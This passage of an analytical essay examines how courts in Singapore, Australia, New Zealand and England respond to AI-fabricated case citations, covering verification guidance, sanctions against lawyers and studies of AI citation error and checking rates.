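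The reasoning works better if public confidence means the trust that lawyers and courts deserve, whatever opinion polls might show. Then an undiscovered false citation damages confidence because people would trust the courts less if they knew about it, which is close to the SRA's test. Mohan seems to have thought along these lines in *Tan Hai Peng*, where the two solicitors asked to settle the costs privately, without a court order. Mohan refused in the interests of both the public and the profession, even though a private settlement would have protected the profession's image.

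### The New Zealand Supreme Court's warnings

The Supreme Court of New Zealand, the country's highest court, linked false citations to public confidence twice in 2026. *Jones v Family Court at Whangārei* (2026) arose from a long dispute over the care of a child. The father, called Mr Jones in the judgment, wanted a "safety hearing", which the Family Court uses to decide whether a parent can safely see a child unsupervised. He lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal. His main complaint to the Supreme Court was that the Court of Appeal had made his helper sit in the public gallery instead of beside him.

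The three judges refused to hear the appeal because the helper's seat could not have changed the result. In his written submissions, three of the citations the judges gave as examples combined a real case name with the wrong reference, and four more real cases did not support the propositions attributed to them. The judges warned that misusing AI in litigation can seriously harm the work of the courts and public confidence in them. They told "persons filing submissions in court" to make sure that every authority is genuine and correctly cited. Relying on false citations could, in serious cases, amount to obstruction of justice or contempt.

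The Supreme Court of New Zealand repeated the warning in May in *Chen v Goodmore Investments (NZ) Ltd* (2026). Liyun Chen had borrowed from two finance companies to refinance her properties and defaulted. She challenged the loans and the sales that followed, and lost in the lower courts. Many of the authorities she gave the Supreme Court were irrelevant or did not exist. She attributed one, "Vélez v Ticketmaster NZ Limited", to the Supreme Court and gave it the number of a real judgment about a failed construction company. The judges said that some cases of this kind may call for costs sanctions but did not impose one on her.

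Both decisions follow the New Zealand Court of Appeal's *Wikeley v Kea Investments Limited* (2024), an appeal about a forged coal contract and a judgment for about US$130 million that Mr Wikeley and his associates had obtained in Kentucky by fraud. The judges dealt with AI only in a footnote. They observed that a document from Mr Wikeley appeared to be AI-generated and cited cases that did not exist, and they pointed to the courts' guidance on checking.

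All three warnings concerned documents from self-represented litigants. In *Jones*, the judges quoted the courts' guideline for non-lawyers and cited *Wikeley* in support of it. None of the three decisions applies the lawyers' conduct rules, so they bind lawyers only by inference. The inference is safe, because "persons filing submissions" includes lawyers and it would be odd if a trained advocate could take less care than a self-represented litigant. But it establishes only that lawyers must meet the same standard as everyone else, not that they owe the court more.

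### Is there evidence that trust falls?

The judgments contain no evidence that false citations have reduced public trust. Tan supported the claim that they do by citing other judgments and a speech by Singapore's Chief Justice. Mohan quoted a passage from *Murray* that mentions a survey, but the survey was about how lawyers in Western Australia use AI.

The judges also quote each other. The sentence in *Jones* about public confidence comes from Dame Victoria Sharp's judgment in *Ayinde*. An Australian appeal court quoted the same sentence in *Helmold*, and Mohan then quoted it from *Helmold*. Judges in all four jurisdictions agree, but much of their agreement repeats one English judge's view.

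A survey might not find that false citations reduce public confidence even if they do, because trust in courts also depends on things such as delay, cost and unpopular decisions, and most people have probably never heard of any of these cases. Publicity could even help, if people who read about a false citation conclude that the system catches such errors. The main reason to expect some damage is repetition. Neilson (2026) describes AI misuse as a fixture of Australian courtrooms, and people may excuse one careless lawyer more easily than many.

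The conduct rules don't require evidence of an effect on public confidence. Applying rule 5.1 means judging what conduct is likely to do, and tribunals have done this without polling, as Bingham did in *Bolton*. This is a good answer to a solicitor who denies breaching the rule, but it does less to explain why the rule should cover citations, because the justification for that is the judges' own prediction about public confidence.

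The duty to check citations can be justified without predicting that public confidence will fall, because false citations waste time and can lead to wrong decisions. Public confidence adds a reason to care about false citations that did no measurable harm, such as an invented case on a minor point that the judge ignored.

### Honest mistakes

Public confidence is one of the few justifications that could support treating honest mistakes strictly. The honesty rules mostly excuse a lawyer who believed the false case was real, but the judge and the opponent suffer the same harm whatever the lawyer believed. In Tan, the court held that citing an invented authority is "wholly impermissible", whether or not the lawyer meant to do it.

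One objection to the public confidence argument is that a sensible member of the public knows people make mistakes, and might think much less of a lawyer who lied about a false citation than of one who made an error and admitted it the same day. If public confidence is the concern, a lawyer's honesty ought to matter a great deal. Treating honest errors very harshly could also give lawyers a reason to hide them.

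*Bolton* offers a partial answer. Bingham considered a lapse without dishonesty less serious than a dishonest one, but still very serious in a profession that depends on trust. But his case involved client money, and he was discussing lapses in integrity. A lawyer who trusted the wrong research tool has been careless, and the threat to public trust is less obvious than when client money is mishandled.

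The more convincing answer is that the mistake is easy to avoid. Mohan said that confirming that the two cases existed would not have been onerous, and Tan noted that a simple search on LawNet, Singapore's legal research service, would have exposed the invented one. A member of the public who learned this would probably ask why nobody had looked. Citing a fabricated case in good faith without checking it is therefore harder to forgive than honestly misreading a difficult judgment, which even a careful lawyer can do.

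The public confidence argument supports a strict duty to check better than it supports strict punishment. Tan made a similar distinction when deciding what the lawyer should pay, treating fairness between the parties as the main consideration and preserving the integrity of the justice system as secondary. Gerrard's decision to withhold the lawyer's name in *JNE24* also gave candour more weight than a strict reading of *Bolton* would suggest.

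### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Most of the harms on the two judges' lists do not depend on who filed the document. An invented case from a litigant like Mr Jones can mislead a judge, spread to other judgments and waste an opponent's time, just as a lawyer's can. People representing themselves account for most of the recorded incidents, but conduct rules do not bind them. If the duty existed only to protect confidence in the courts, it would be strange for it to fall most heavily on lawyers, who are the smaller group.

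The courts expect everyone, not only lawyers, to check citations. Singapore's guide to generative AI, quoted in Tan, makes people without lawyers responsible for independently verifying what they file, in almost the same words it uses for lawyers. For lawyers, this is also a professional obligation, which a regulator can enforce.

Lawyers are held to a higher standard than self-represented litigants partly because judges rely on them more. A judge is likely to read a self-represented litigant's submissions with some suspicion and look up an unfamiliar case, but may accept the same citation from a barrister. A lawyer's false citation is therefore more likely to go unnoticed and affect the decision.

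Lawyers also have training, access to research databases and a legal monopoly on much court work. Bingham's remark about the price of membership applies because the public gives lawyers this privileged position on the understanding that they are reliable. A person who cannot afford a lawyer has made no such bargain and may not know that legal databases exist.

These reasons have more to do with trust in the profession than with trust in the courts, and the codes protect the two to different degrees. Rule 5.1 in Australia refers to both. In England and Wales, Principle 2 and Core Duty 5 concern trust in lawyers, although Principle 1 separately covers the administration of justice. The SRA ranks public confidence above an individual client's interests, so Principle 2 can prevail over a client's wish to save money on checking. New Zealand's statutory purpose concerns trust in legal services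 and does not itself include such a ranking, so a New Zealand lawyer with the same kind of client would have to rely on the overriding duty to the court.

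## What a lawyer must check, and against what

Courts expect everyone who files a document to verify it, but verifying can mean anything from a ten-second search to an afternoon's reading. Courts in Singapore and Australia have spelled out much of what they expect in guides and practice notes, several of them issued in 2026. Between them, the guides and the judgments call for six checks:

1. The source exists.
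2. The name and the citation number belong to the same source.
3. Any quotation is exact and comes from that source.
4. The source supports the point.
5. The source is still good law, meaning that no later decision or statute has displaced it.
6. The lawyer has read it.

Someone without legal training could do the first three checks with a good database. The rest need a lawyer, because whether a decision supports a point depends on what the court had to decide and how it reasoned.

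In *Kaur v RMIT* [2024] VSCA 264, a decision of Victoria's Court of Appeal, checking that a case existed was not enough. Finding the case shows only that a court decided something under that name, and the judge needs to know what the court decided.

### What each court requires

The Supreme Court of Singapore's *Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Court Users* (2024) has applied in all the country's main courts since 1 October 2024. Court users must fact-check and proofread AI output and adapt it to their own case. They must verify that each case, statute, textbook or article exists and stands for the legal position attributed to it, and that quotations are accurate and come from the right source. They must check these against a source known to be accurate, and may not use one generative AI tool to confirm another's output.

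Victoria now has almost the same list. The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) issued Practice Note SC Gen 25 on 14 May to replace its *Guidelines for Litigants* (2024). The new note adds that AI-generated content must be current, complete and applicable to the jurisdiction, and that people must verify it "with meaningful human control".

The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note* (2026), dated 16 April, requires the person responsible for a document to have confirmed that the authorities exist and support the proposition stated. They must also have confirmed that any evidence cited exists and is, or will be, before the court, and that chronologies are accurate.

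The *FCFCOA Practice Direction* of the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia, which decided *JNE24* and *Pasuengos*, followed on 29 May. It requires sources to be both real and current, and court users must not assume that a tool is reliable because it is paid, commercial or closed to the public.

In New South Wales, by contrast, an author who has used generative AI for written submissions must verify in the submissions themselves that every citation and reference to evidence exists, is accurate and is relevant to the proceedings. This rule is in the Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23, which the District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts and reproduces. Andrew Bell, the state's Chief Justice, opened a review of the note in November 2025 and invited submissions from the profession (Bell, 2025). The review was still under way in June 2026, according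 to the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's list of guidance in force across Australia, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Other courts in the state have continued to adopt the note during the review. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2026), for example, adopted it from 12 January.

The Courts of New Zealand guidelines, from December 2023, are the oldest and least specific of these documents, and contain no list of checks. Under them, lawyers must check the accuracy of anything a chatbot gives them, and an "appropriately qualified person" should do this before the material reaches a court.

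In England and Wales the general duty comes from *Ayinde*. In 2026 the Upper Tribunal added a declaration that cited cases exist and support the point they are cited for. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, has been working on the use of AI in court documents.

The table shows which checks each court demands expressly. "General accuracy" means that the check follows from a broader duty to be accurate.

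| Court | Source exists | Quotation exact | Supports the point | Still good law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court of Singapore | Required | Required | Required | Warning that AI may miss changes in the law |
| Supreme Court of Victoria | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Federal Court of Australia | Required | General accuracy | Required | General accuracy |
| Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia | Required | Required | Required | Required |
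| District Court of New South Wales, applying SC Gen 23 | Required | Must be "accurate" | Must be "relevant" | General accuracy |
| Courts of New Zealand | General accuracy | General accuracy | General accuracy | Warning that output may be out of date |
| England and Wales: *Ayinde* and the Upper Tribunal | Required | General accuracy | Required in the declaration | General accuracy |

The New South Wales wording may not require a lawyer to check that a case supports the proposition it is cited for. A case can be relevant to the proceedings and still not support that proposition, or even contradict it. "Accurate" might cover what the author attributes to the case, but it could also mean only that the name and number are right. The other Australian courts avoid this problem by requiring that the authority support the proposition.

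None of the Australian, Singapore or New Zealand documents separately requires lawyers to check that a case's name matches its citation number, although many fabrications show up as a mismatch between the two. The invented authority in Tan, like El Gendi, had the real number of an unrelated case.

The same documents do not expressly require lawyers to read the cases they cite, but the court in *Tan* did, at least for the lawyer who argues the matter. Counsel who appeared at the hearings "was expected to have read, understood and properly assessed" each case before citing it, even though he blamed a junior for the error. The judge in *Pasuengos* made a similar point when he criticised the solicitors for not assessing their authorities. For the other courts, a duty to read is an inference, though a strong one, because nobody can confirm that a case supports a proposition without reading at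 least the relevant passage.

Reading only that passage is risky. Judges often set out an argument at length before rejecting it, and some judgments include a dissent, so a sentence that looks like a ruling may be the losing side's argument or a dissenting judge's view. The fourth check probably involves at least reading enough to know whose view the passage gives and whether the court agreed with it. None of the courts has said that a lawyer must read every judgment in full.

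Under the Federal Circuit and Family Court's direction, signing or filing a document now indicates that the people who prepared it consider it accurate, appropriate and complete, and that it complies with the direction. Because the direction requires verification, a lawyer who signs without checking comes much closer to making a false statement than Hussain did in *Al-Haroun*. The direction is too new for anyone to know whether judges will treat such a signature as dishonest.

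### Authoritative sources

In *Ayinde*, the judges gave examples of authoritative sources: the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The Australian documents point to AustLII for cases and to the official legislation sites. Singapore's guide refers people without lawyers to the courts' judgment site and to Singapore Statutes Online. All of these sources let a lawyer read the text of the judgment or statute itself.

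Finding a case in a free database is often enough to prove that it exists, but failing to find it there doesn't prove that it is fake. The test in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) included 132 genuine American citations that returned nothing on CourtListener, a large free collection of court opinions. One of the AI models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, treated 65.9% of those as fabricated. A person could make the same mistake with an old or unreported decision. Whether or not the case is real, a lawyer who can't get a copy of the judgment can't check what it decided and shouldn't cite it.

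Free collections are also weaker on the fifth check. CourtListener does not show whether a precedent is still good law. Lawyers usually rely on a citator for that, which is a service that lists later decisions mentioning a case and shows how they treated it.

Deciding what counts as an independent source is harder when a research product combines a database with a language model. SC Gen 23 exempts legal research software that uses AI only to search legal materials. But it also lists Westlaw Precision and Lexis Advance AI among the generative programs it covers, so a lawyer may move from exempt to covered use by clicking from a list of results to a written summary on the same screen. The Supreme Court of Victoria has the clearest rule. A lawyer can verify a case by opening the original judgment inside an AI tool and reading it there, but not by asking an AI tool whether the case exists or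 contains what another tool has attributed to it.

### Disclosure, evidence and confidential material

The same documents also regulate the use of AI in litigation to prepare evidence and handle confidential information, and they set out when a lawyer must disclose AI use to the court.

| Court | Telling the court about AI use | Evidence | Confidential material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court of Singapore | Only if the court asks; the user must then identify the AI-generated parts and explain how they were verified | AI may produce a first draft of an affidavit but may not create, embellish, strengthen or dilute evidence | No unauthorised disclosure; anything typed into a chatbot may become public |
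| Courts of New Zealand | Only if the court or tribunal asks | No specific rule for affidavits | Generally, enter only information already in the public domain |
| District Court of New South Wales, applying SC Gen 23 | Verification statement in submissions that used AI; affidavits must state that AI did not generate their content | AI may not generate affidavits or witness statements; expert reports need the court's permission | Suppressed, subpoenaed or compelled material only in a controlled tool that does not train on it, and only for that case |
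| Supreme Court of Victoria | If the court directs; users must be ready to identify the AI-generated parts | Particular caution; statements must reflect the witness's own knowledge and words | Nothing confidential in public tools; closed tools only after checking their terms or settings |
| Federal Court of Australia | If the court requires, and always for certain evidence | Disclosure at the start of the document if AI analysed information a witness relies on, created images or recordings, or might affect admissibility | Users must check restrictions first; even a closed tool may breach them if outputs are reused |
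| Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia | Only if asked, except for expert witnesses | Statements must be in the witness's own words; experts must certify that they have read the direction | Conditions similar to those in New South Wales; users should also turn off chat history and web search |

Most of the courts do not require routine disclosure of AI use. Singapore's guide does not require it because the person who files a document is fully responsible for it however they produced it, so disclosure would add little. New Zealand's similar reasoning is that checking for accuracy should already have dealt with the main risks.

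New South Wales requires more from people who know they have used AI, but the weakness of its rule is that it depends on their knowing. A lawyer who copies a case from an AI summary above a list of search results, as the junior in *Pasuengos* did, may not realise that SC Gen 23 applies and so will not add a statement. A declaration about the citations themselves, such as the Upper Tribunal's, avoids this problem because somebody must confirm that each case is real, wherever it came from.

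Rules on evidence are stricter than rules on legal argument because a judge can look up a cited case but cannot look up a witness's original account if software has rephrased it.

The confidentiality rules can make research less reliable. Turning off web search, as the Federal Circuit and Family Court directs where the option exists, reduces the risk of leaking a client's information, but it also limits a general chatbot to what it learned in training. A lawyer could use separate tools or sessions for confidential documents and legal research.

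### How often models invent cases

Liu and colleagues tested whether better models would solve the problem, as many lawyers had hoped. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, which appeared between late 2023 and late 2025. Each had been the default for free users. The prompts asked for American legal documents like those that had got people into trouble, and the models produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked up every citation and counted it as fabricated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its number.

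The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The difference between the best GPT-4o model and GPT-5.1 is too large to plausibly be due to sampling error.

These percentages are per citation, and a submission usually contains many. If errors were independent, a document with 30 citations would have about a 31% chance of containing at least one fabrication at the best rate, and about 87% at the GPT-5.1 rate. The later models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones. That may improve the arguments, but a lawyer is less likely to know from memory whether an obscure case is real.

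The study did not count real cases cited for points they don't support, so the total error rate must be higher. But the last model it tested dates from late 2025, and companies have released stronger ones since, so the rate may now be lower. The study also covered only American law. The New Zealand guidelines warned in 2023 that chatbots seemed to have had little training on New Zealand legal material, which would make invented citations more likely there, but I know of no comparable count for any of the four jurisdictions.

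### How well software catches bad citations

The same researchers tested whether AI could do the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 statements, written by language models, about what a case had decided. There were five kinds of error: non-existent cases, names that did not match numbers, wrong page references, altered quotations and misdescribed decisions. Each AI system had to mark the faulty passages.

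Two numbers describe how well a checker does. Recall is the share of the real errors that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. A checker can score well on one by doing badly on the other, for instance by flagging everything. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two. The best system was Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, with web search and access to CourtListener. Its precision was 76.1% and its recall 62.8%, for an F1 of 68.8%. GPT-5, in a system the researchers built, caught more of the errors, 84.4%, but about three in five of its flags were false alarms.

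Recall matters most to a lawyer, because one bad citation is enough to bring them before a judge. If a submission has three bad citations, a checker with 62.8% recall would on average catch about two. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, because about a quarter of the citations in the dataset were faulty, far more than in a normal filing.

Almost all the systems caught more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed decisions, but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because page numbers for many American cases are available only in commercial databases. Recent judgments in the four jurisdictions have numbered paragraphs, so references to specific passages should be easier to check there.

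*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models can detect when a real case does not support the point it is cited for. Verma gave fourteen model configurations a passage of legal writing and the text of the source it cited. When he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, they detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When he kept the case and changed only the cited page, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. Telling them to check the page itself helped, but also produced more false alarms.

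The test isolates the skill needed for the fourth check, which is distinguishing a passage that establishes a point from one that is only about the same subject. But its figures do not measure how often citations are unsupported, because citing the wrong page of the right case is a less serious fault than citing a case that does not support the argument at all.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, used 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court to build 3,396 short claims of the kind lawyers put in brackets after a citation. Each claim was correct, contradicted the decision, or described something the decision never mentioned. Seven models read the full decision and classified each claim.

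The best model was right 97% of the time, though the researchers had also used it to extract sample claims from real briefs, which may have helped it. Together, the seven models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that had no basis in it. The weakest model accepted nearly 49% of the claims with no basis. Some of these mistakes would not trouble a lawyer. In one, the models accepted a plain-English description of an offence that the decision identified only by its section number.

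### Does Singapore's ban fit the evidence?

Singapore's rule that one generative AI tool cannot confirm another's output dates from 2024, when the tools were weaker. But relying on a chatbot's confirmation, the practice the rule mainly targeted, is still a bad idea. The New Zealand guidelines and the Federal Court's practice note both warn that a chatbot may confirm that information is accurate when it is not. The lawyer in *JNE24* relied on this kind of confirmation.

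Liu and colleagues also tested their models without search, which is close to asking a chatbot whether a citation is right. GPT-5 caught 58.2% of the errors this way, and most of its flags were wrong. With search, it caught 84.4%. On those figures, a lawyer who treated the chatbot's answer as verification would miss about two in five errors.

The case for a ban is less clear when the software searches a database and compares the citation with the judgment. A ban makes little practical difference to the first two checks, since an ordinary search does the same job without a language model. Help would be most valuable with the fourth check, which takes the most reading, but in the tests the tools were least dependable there. So the ban still fits the evidence if it means that AI cannot be the only check.

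Read literally, though, Singapore's wording may go further than it needs to. It could cover a lawyer who verifies the citations by reading every case and then runs an AI checker as well, which can only help. Liu and colleagues' system found more than ten citation mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. New South Wales dealt with this in January 2025 by amending SC Gen 23 to say that verification must not be "solely" by generative AI, a change the Supreme Court of New South Wales (2025) described as a clarification. Singapore could adopt that word, and Victoria's allowance for original judgments held inside an AI tool, without weakening the duty.

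The strongest argument for going further is that different models make different mistakes. Only eight of Demir and Canbaz's 3,396 claims fooled all seven models. Demir later tested this on a dataset in which a model must pick the holding (the point a case decided) that belongs with a citation. In some items he removed the right answer, and the language models still picked a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time. Accepting an answer only when a second, different kind of model agreed cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of items for the strongest language model, so both models still agreed on a wrong answer in nearly one item in ten.

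To justify letting AI replace the human check, a court would need evidence that these studies do not supply:

- Tests on Singapore judgments and statutes, since all four studies used American law.
- Tests on errors from real filings, at the rate at which they really occur.
- A comparison with lawyers doing the same work under ordinary time pressure. If lawyers miss more unsupported citations than the software does, insisting on a human check alone would make filings less accurate.

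The comparison with lawyers is probably the most important and the hardest to run. A court might also relax the rule one check at a time, starting with whether a cited authority exists, which the software already checks well.

### Three bad citations in one paragraph

Suppose an AI system drafts this paragraph for an English court. The facts are invented, and so is the first case.

The council had to house Ms Brown while it reviewed its decision: *R (El Gendi) v Camden LBC* [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin). Its solicitor relied on unchecked AI research and told the court that it did not. Managing partners must take "practical and effective steps" to prevent this: *Ayinde v Haringey LBC* [2025] EWHC 1383 (Admin). A solicitor who is careless in this way lacks integrity: *Wingate v Solicitors Regulation Authority* [2018] EWCA Civ 366.

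The first citation fails at once, because a search for the case name finds nothing. The sentence would still be wrong with a real case cited, because councils have a power, not a duty, to house someone during a review. In Tan's case the principle was sound, so the lawyer could substitute a genuine authority. Here the lawyer has to delete the sentence or rewrite the argument.

*Ayinde* exists, and the name and number match. The lawyer has to open the right judgment, because Mr Justice Ritchie's earlier decision in the same dispute has almost the same name but a different number, [2025] EWHC 1040 (Admin). Searching the later judgment for the quoted words finds nothing, because the judges called for "practical and effective measures". The quotation keeps the court's meaning but gets one word wrong, and the lawyer corrects it because Singapore, Victoria and the Federal Circuit and Family Court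 all expressly require exact quotations. When Liu and colleagues planted errors of this kind, GPT-5 caught nearly all of them.

*Wingate* passes the first three checks because the case is real, the number is right, and there is no quotation to compare. The case is also about solicitors and integrity, so a lawyer who skimmed the opening paragraphs would be reassured. A lawyer has to read Lord Justice Jackson's explanation to see that he did not hold that carelessness shows a lack of integrity. An AI checker could easily accept the citation because the topic fits, which is the reason Verma identified.

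A hurried author could honestly state, in SC Gen 23's wording, that the *Wingate* citation exists, is accurate and is relevant, but could not honestly make the declaration the Upper Tribunal requires, that it supports the point.

The lawyer then has to use a citator to check whether later decisions have changed the position in *Ayinde* or *Wingate*, and read anything important it lists. If nothing has changed, the lawyer can keep the corrected sentence about managing partners. The claim about integrity needs different authority, or a more modest wording that *Wingate* supports.

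## What happens to lawyers who did not check

A court that receives a false citation can criticise the lawyer who filed it, make the lawyer pay costs or begin contempt proceedings. The lawyer's regulator, or the tribunal that hears its cases, can restrict or remove the lawyer's right to practise. Courts refer many of these lawyers to their regulators, but few referrals have led to a published result.

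### From criticism to prison

The fullest list of a court's options comes from Sharp (2025), in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*. In rough order of gravity, an English court can:

- criticise the lawyer publicly in a judgment
- make a costs order, including a wasted costs order that the lawyer must pay personally
- strike out the case, which ends it without a trial
- refer the lawyer to the regulator
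- begin contempt proceedings, which can lead to up to two years in prison
- refer the matter to the police.

A police investigation would concern perverting the course of justice, a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson expected referrals to the police to be extremely rare. They knew of one barrister who had gone to prison for 12 months after deliberately having someone else put a fake authority before a court. He was later disbarred, in a 2008 decision that did not involve AI.

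Striking out a case punishes the client for the lawyer's mistake, so it is rarely appropriate when a lawyer cites false cases. It was appropriate in *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2025), in which a solicitor appealing against being struck off the roll cited 25 cases that do not exist. The regulator pointed this out well before the hearing, but he neither withdrew nor explained the citations. The High Court struck out his grounds of appeal as an abuse of its process.

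Sharp and Johnson listed seven factors that are likely to affect a court's choice:

- the importance of setting and enforcing proper standards
- how the false material came to be before the court
- whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation
- what the lawyer did to limit the damage
- the time and money that the other parties and the court spent on the problem
- the effect on the case itself
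- the need to deal with cases justly and at proportionate cost.

Two of the seven listed factors concern the lawyer's behaviour after someone discovers the false citations. The list does not include the number of false citations.

The judges accepted that public criticism hurts, but thought it would rarely be enough on its own, given the risk that fake material poses to justice. They expected a referral to be appropriate in most cases. Judges had sometimes been more lenient earlier. In April 2025 a county court judge raised the possibility of referring Sarah Forey, the barrister in *Ayinde*, over a different set of invented cases, but accepted assurances from her and her head of chambers instead.

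A court that suspects contempt must consider whether to begin proceedings, but it can decide not to, as the court did with Forey. A judge seems to have made the same choice in 2026, in an appeal over a small claim about the return of goods. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Transcript of judgment re contempt* (2026), the judge called a hearing because three documents from the appellant's former solicitors contained incorrect citations and looked AI-generated. Solicitor News' *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations* (2026) reported that the judge referred two solicitors and their firm to the SRA.

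### The test for a personal costs order

Judges in England and Singapore use a three-stage test to decide whether a lawyer should personally pay costs. It comes from *Ridehalgh v Horsefield* (1994), an English Court of Appeal decision that Singapore's Court of Appeal adopted in 1997. The judge asks:

1. Did the lawyer act improperly, unreasonably or negligently?
2. If so, did that cause the other side unnecessary costs?
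3. If so, is it just in all the circumstances to make the lawyer pay some or all of those costs?

The three words in the first question overlap. Improper conduct includes any significant breach of a substantial duty in a conduct code, and anything that professional opinion would regard as improper even if no rule forbids it. Conduct is unreasonable if it has no reasonable explanation. Negligence is a lack of the competence reasonably expected of ordinary members of the profession. A lawyer who sincerely believed a case was real can therefore fail that test by not looking it up, although most of the honesty rules would excuse that lawyer.

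The second question limits the court's power. Tan gave the example of a lawyer who finds the invented case and corrects the error before the other side has spent anything. The court would then have no basis for a personal costs order, so lawyers have a financial reason to correct errors quickly.

### The "placeholder" case

In *Tajudin*, Tan applied the test. The claimants had won a default judgment against a woman who had not responded to their claim, and she applied to set it aside. Their lawyer expected her to rely on Singapore's moneylending legislation. On 1 June 2025 he filed submissions citing a case for the principle that isolated loans between acquaintances are not moneylending. The case did not exist, and it was missing from the bundle of authorities he filed the next day.

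On 4 June, Tan directed both sides to file copies of every authority they cited. The claimants' lawyer did not act on the missing case until 18 July, when the other side's lawyer emailed to say he could not find it.

The claimants' lawyer then described the problem in several ways:

- On 21 July, the day before the hearing, he filed amended submissions without permission, with a real case in place of the invented one. He told the court that he was correcting typographical errors.
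- At the hearing he said that the case had been "wrongly cited". Only when Tan questioned him did he admit that it did not exist. He said that a junior lawyer had done the original work.
- On 31 July, during the argument about costs, he said that the principle was real and that he had used a "placeholder case". When Tan asked whether AI was involved, he said for the first time that the junior "would have run this through an AI app".

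A placeholder is a temporary entry the writer intends to replace. Tan thought the word trivialised what the lawyer had done, since the lawyer knew AI had invented the case.

In Tan, the court found the lawyer's conduct improper, unreasonable and negligent. It was improper because he had not verified the case, had not filed a copy of every authority despite a direct order, and, "of gravest concern", had been less than candid with the court. It was unreasonable because there was no reasonable explanation for the citation or his descriptions of it. It was negligent because a competent lawyer would have checked. The court gave no weight to the claim about the junior, partly because the lawyer had offered no evidence for it and partly because he was responsible for supervising the junior's work.

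At the second stage, Tan found that the other side had spent time looking for the case, alerting the lawyer and raising the matter in court. At the third, it gave fairness between the parties more weight than deterrence or the integrity of the justice system.

Tan ordered the lawyer to pay 800 Singapore dollars. The other side had not proposed a figure, and the court's costs guidelines do not cover invented cases. Tan refused to base the sum on how many cases were invented. Following *Ridehalgh*, Tan treated personal costs as mainly compensation and said that the proper response to sufficiently serious misconduct is disciplinary action, not a larger costs order.

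Tan's reasoning is somewhat inconsistent. If the order is compensation, the amount should depend on what the other side lost, but Tan said it depended particularly on how egregious the conduct was. On that basis, $800 is low for a lawyer who had tried to conceal the problem. The order makes more sense if the seriousness of his conduct mainly explains why he had to pay at all, and the small loss explains the amount.

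Tan also directed both lawyers to give their clients a copy of the court's directions. Tan did not order a disciplinary referral or decide whether the lawyer had broken a conduct rule, so someone else would have to start any disciplinary action.

### Australia: one restricted certificate and many referrals

The best-documented regulatory sanction in Australia concerns a Victorian solicitor whom the court called "Mr Dayal". In 2024 he gave a family court judge a list and summary of authorities produced with an AI tool built into his firm's practice management software. According to Hearsay, the authorities did not exist. Extracts from the judgment on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024) record that he apologised unconditionally, said he had not fully understood how the tool worked, and asked the judge not to refer him.

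The judge accepted the lawyer's apology and thought he was unlikely to do it again. She referred him anyway because the growing use of AI in legal work made an investigation a matter of public interest, according to Lawyers Weekly's *First ever Aussie lawyer sanctioned for AI use*.

The Victorian Legal Services Board changed the terms of Mr Dayal's practising certificate on 19 August 2025. According to its *Statement on the ‘Mr Dayal’ matter* (2025), he can no longer be a principal (a lawyer who runs a practice), operate his own firm or handle trust money, which lawyers hold for clients. He must work as an employee under supervision for two years, and he and his supervisor must report to the Board every three months. *Commissioner update October 2025* (Millard, 2025) described the action as an Australian first.

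The other main outcomes have come from courts:

- In *Murray*, the native title case with footnotes to reports that did not exist, the Federal Court of Australia made the claimants' solicitors pay personally the costs that their use of AI had caused the other parties.
- In December 2025, three appeal judges of the Federal Circuit and Family Court referred a solicitor, "Ms G", and two barristers because they wanted regulators to know about examples of such difficulties, as Neilson (2025), in *Solicitor, two counsel referred to regulator for AI use*, reported.
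- In September 2026, the same court ordered a migration lawyer to pay about $9,000 personally. The order covered his courtroom conduct generally, of which AI was only one part, according to Neilson (2026), in *$9k penalty for lawyer’s ‘unacceptable’ use of AI*. The judge also reprimanded him, as Carolino (2026), in *FCFCOA sanctions lawyer for improper genAI use in migration case*, reported.

Judges often cite *Helmold & Mariya (No 2)* (Aldridge, Campton and Christie, 2025), an appeal over parenting orders. However, the person who had used AI was representing himself, not acting as a lawyer, according to the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer (2026). The decision's warnings are useful, but it provides little evidence of how courts punish lawyers.

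No Australian disciplinary tribunal appears to have published a decision in 2026 punishing a lawyer for AI-generated citations. The many referrals may still lead to such decisions.

### England after the *Ayinde* referrals

Sharp and Johnson asked the Bar Standards Board to consider whether Forey had told the truth, how her list of cases came to be deleted, and whether her chambers had supervised her properly. They asked the SRA to look at how Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the law centre, had responded to the council's letters and whether he had made sure that Forey was competent to do the work.

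As of early December 2026, 18 months after the judgment, neither regulator appears to have published a result for Forey, Amadigwe or Abid Hussain, the solicitor in *Al-Haroun*. An investigation that ends without action may never become public, so these cases may already be closed. In 2025 the Law Gazette expected English regulators to watch the Victorian sanction as a possible benchmark, because they had not yet decided a case of their own.

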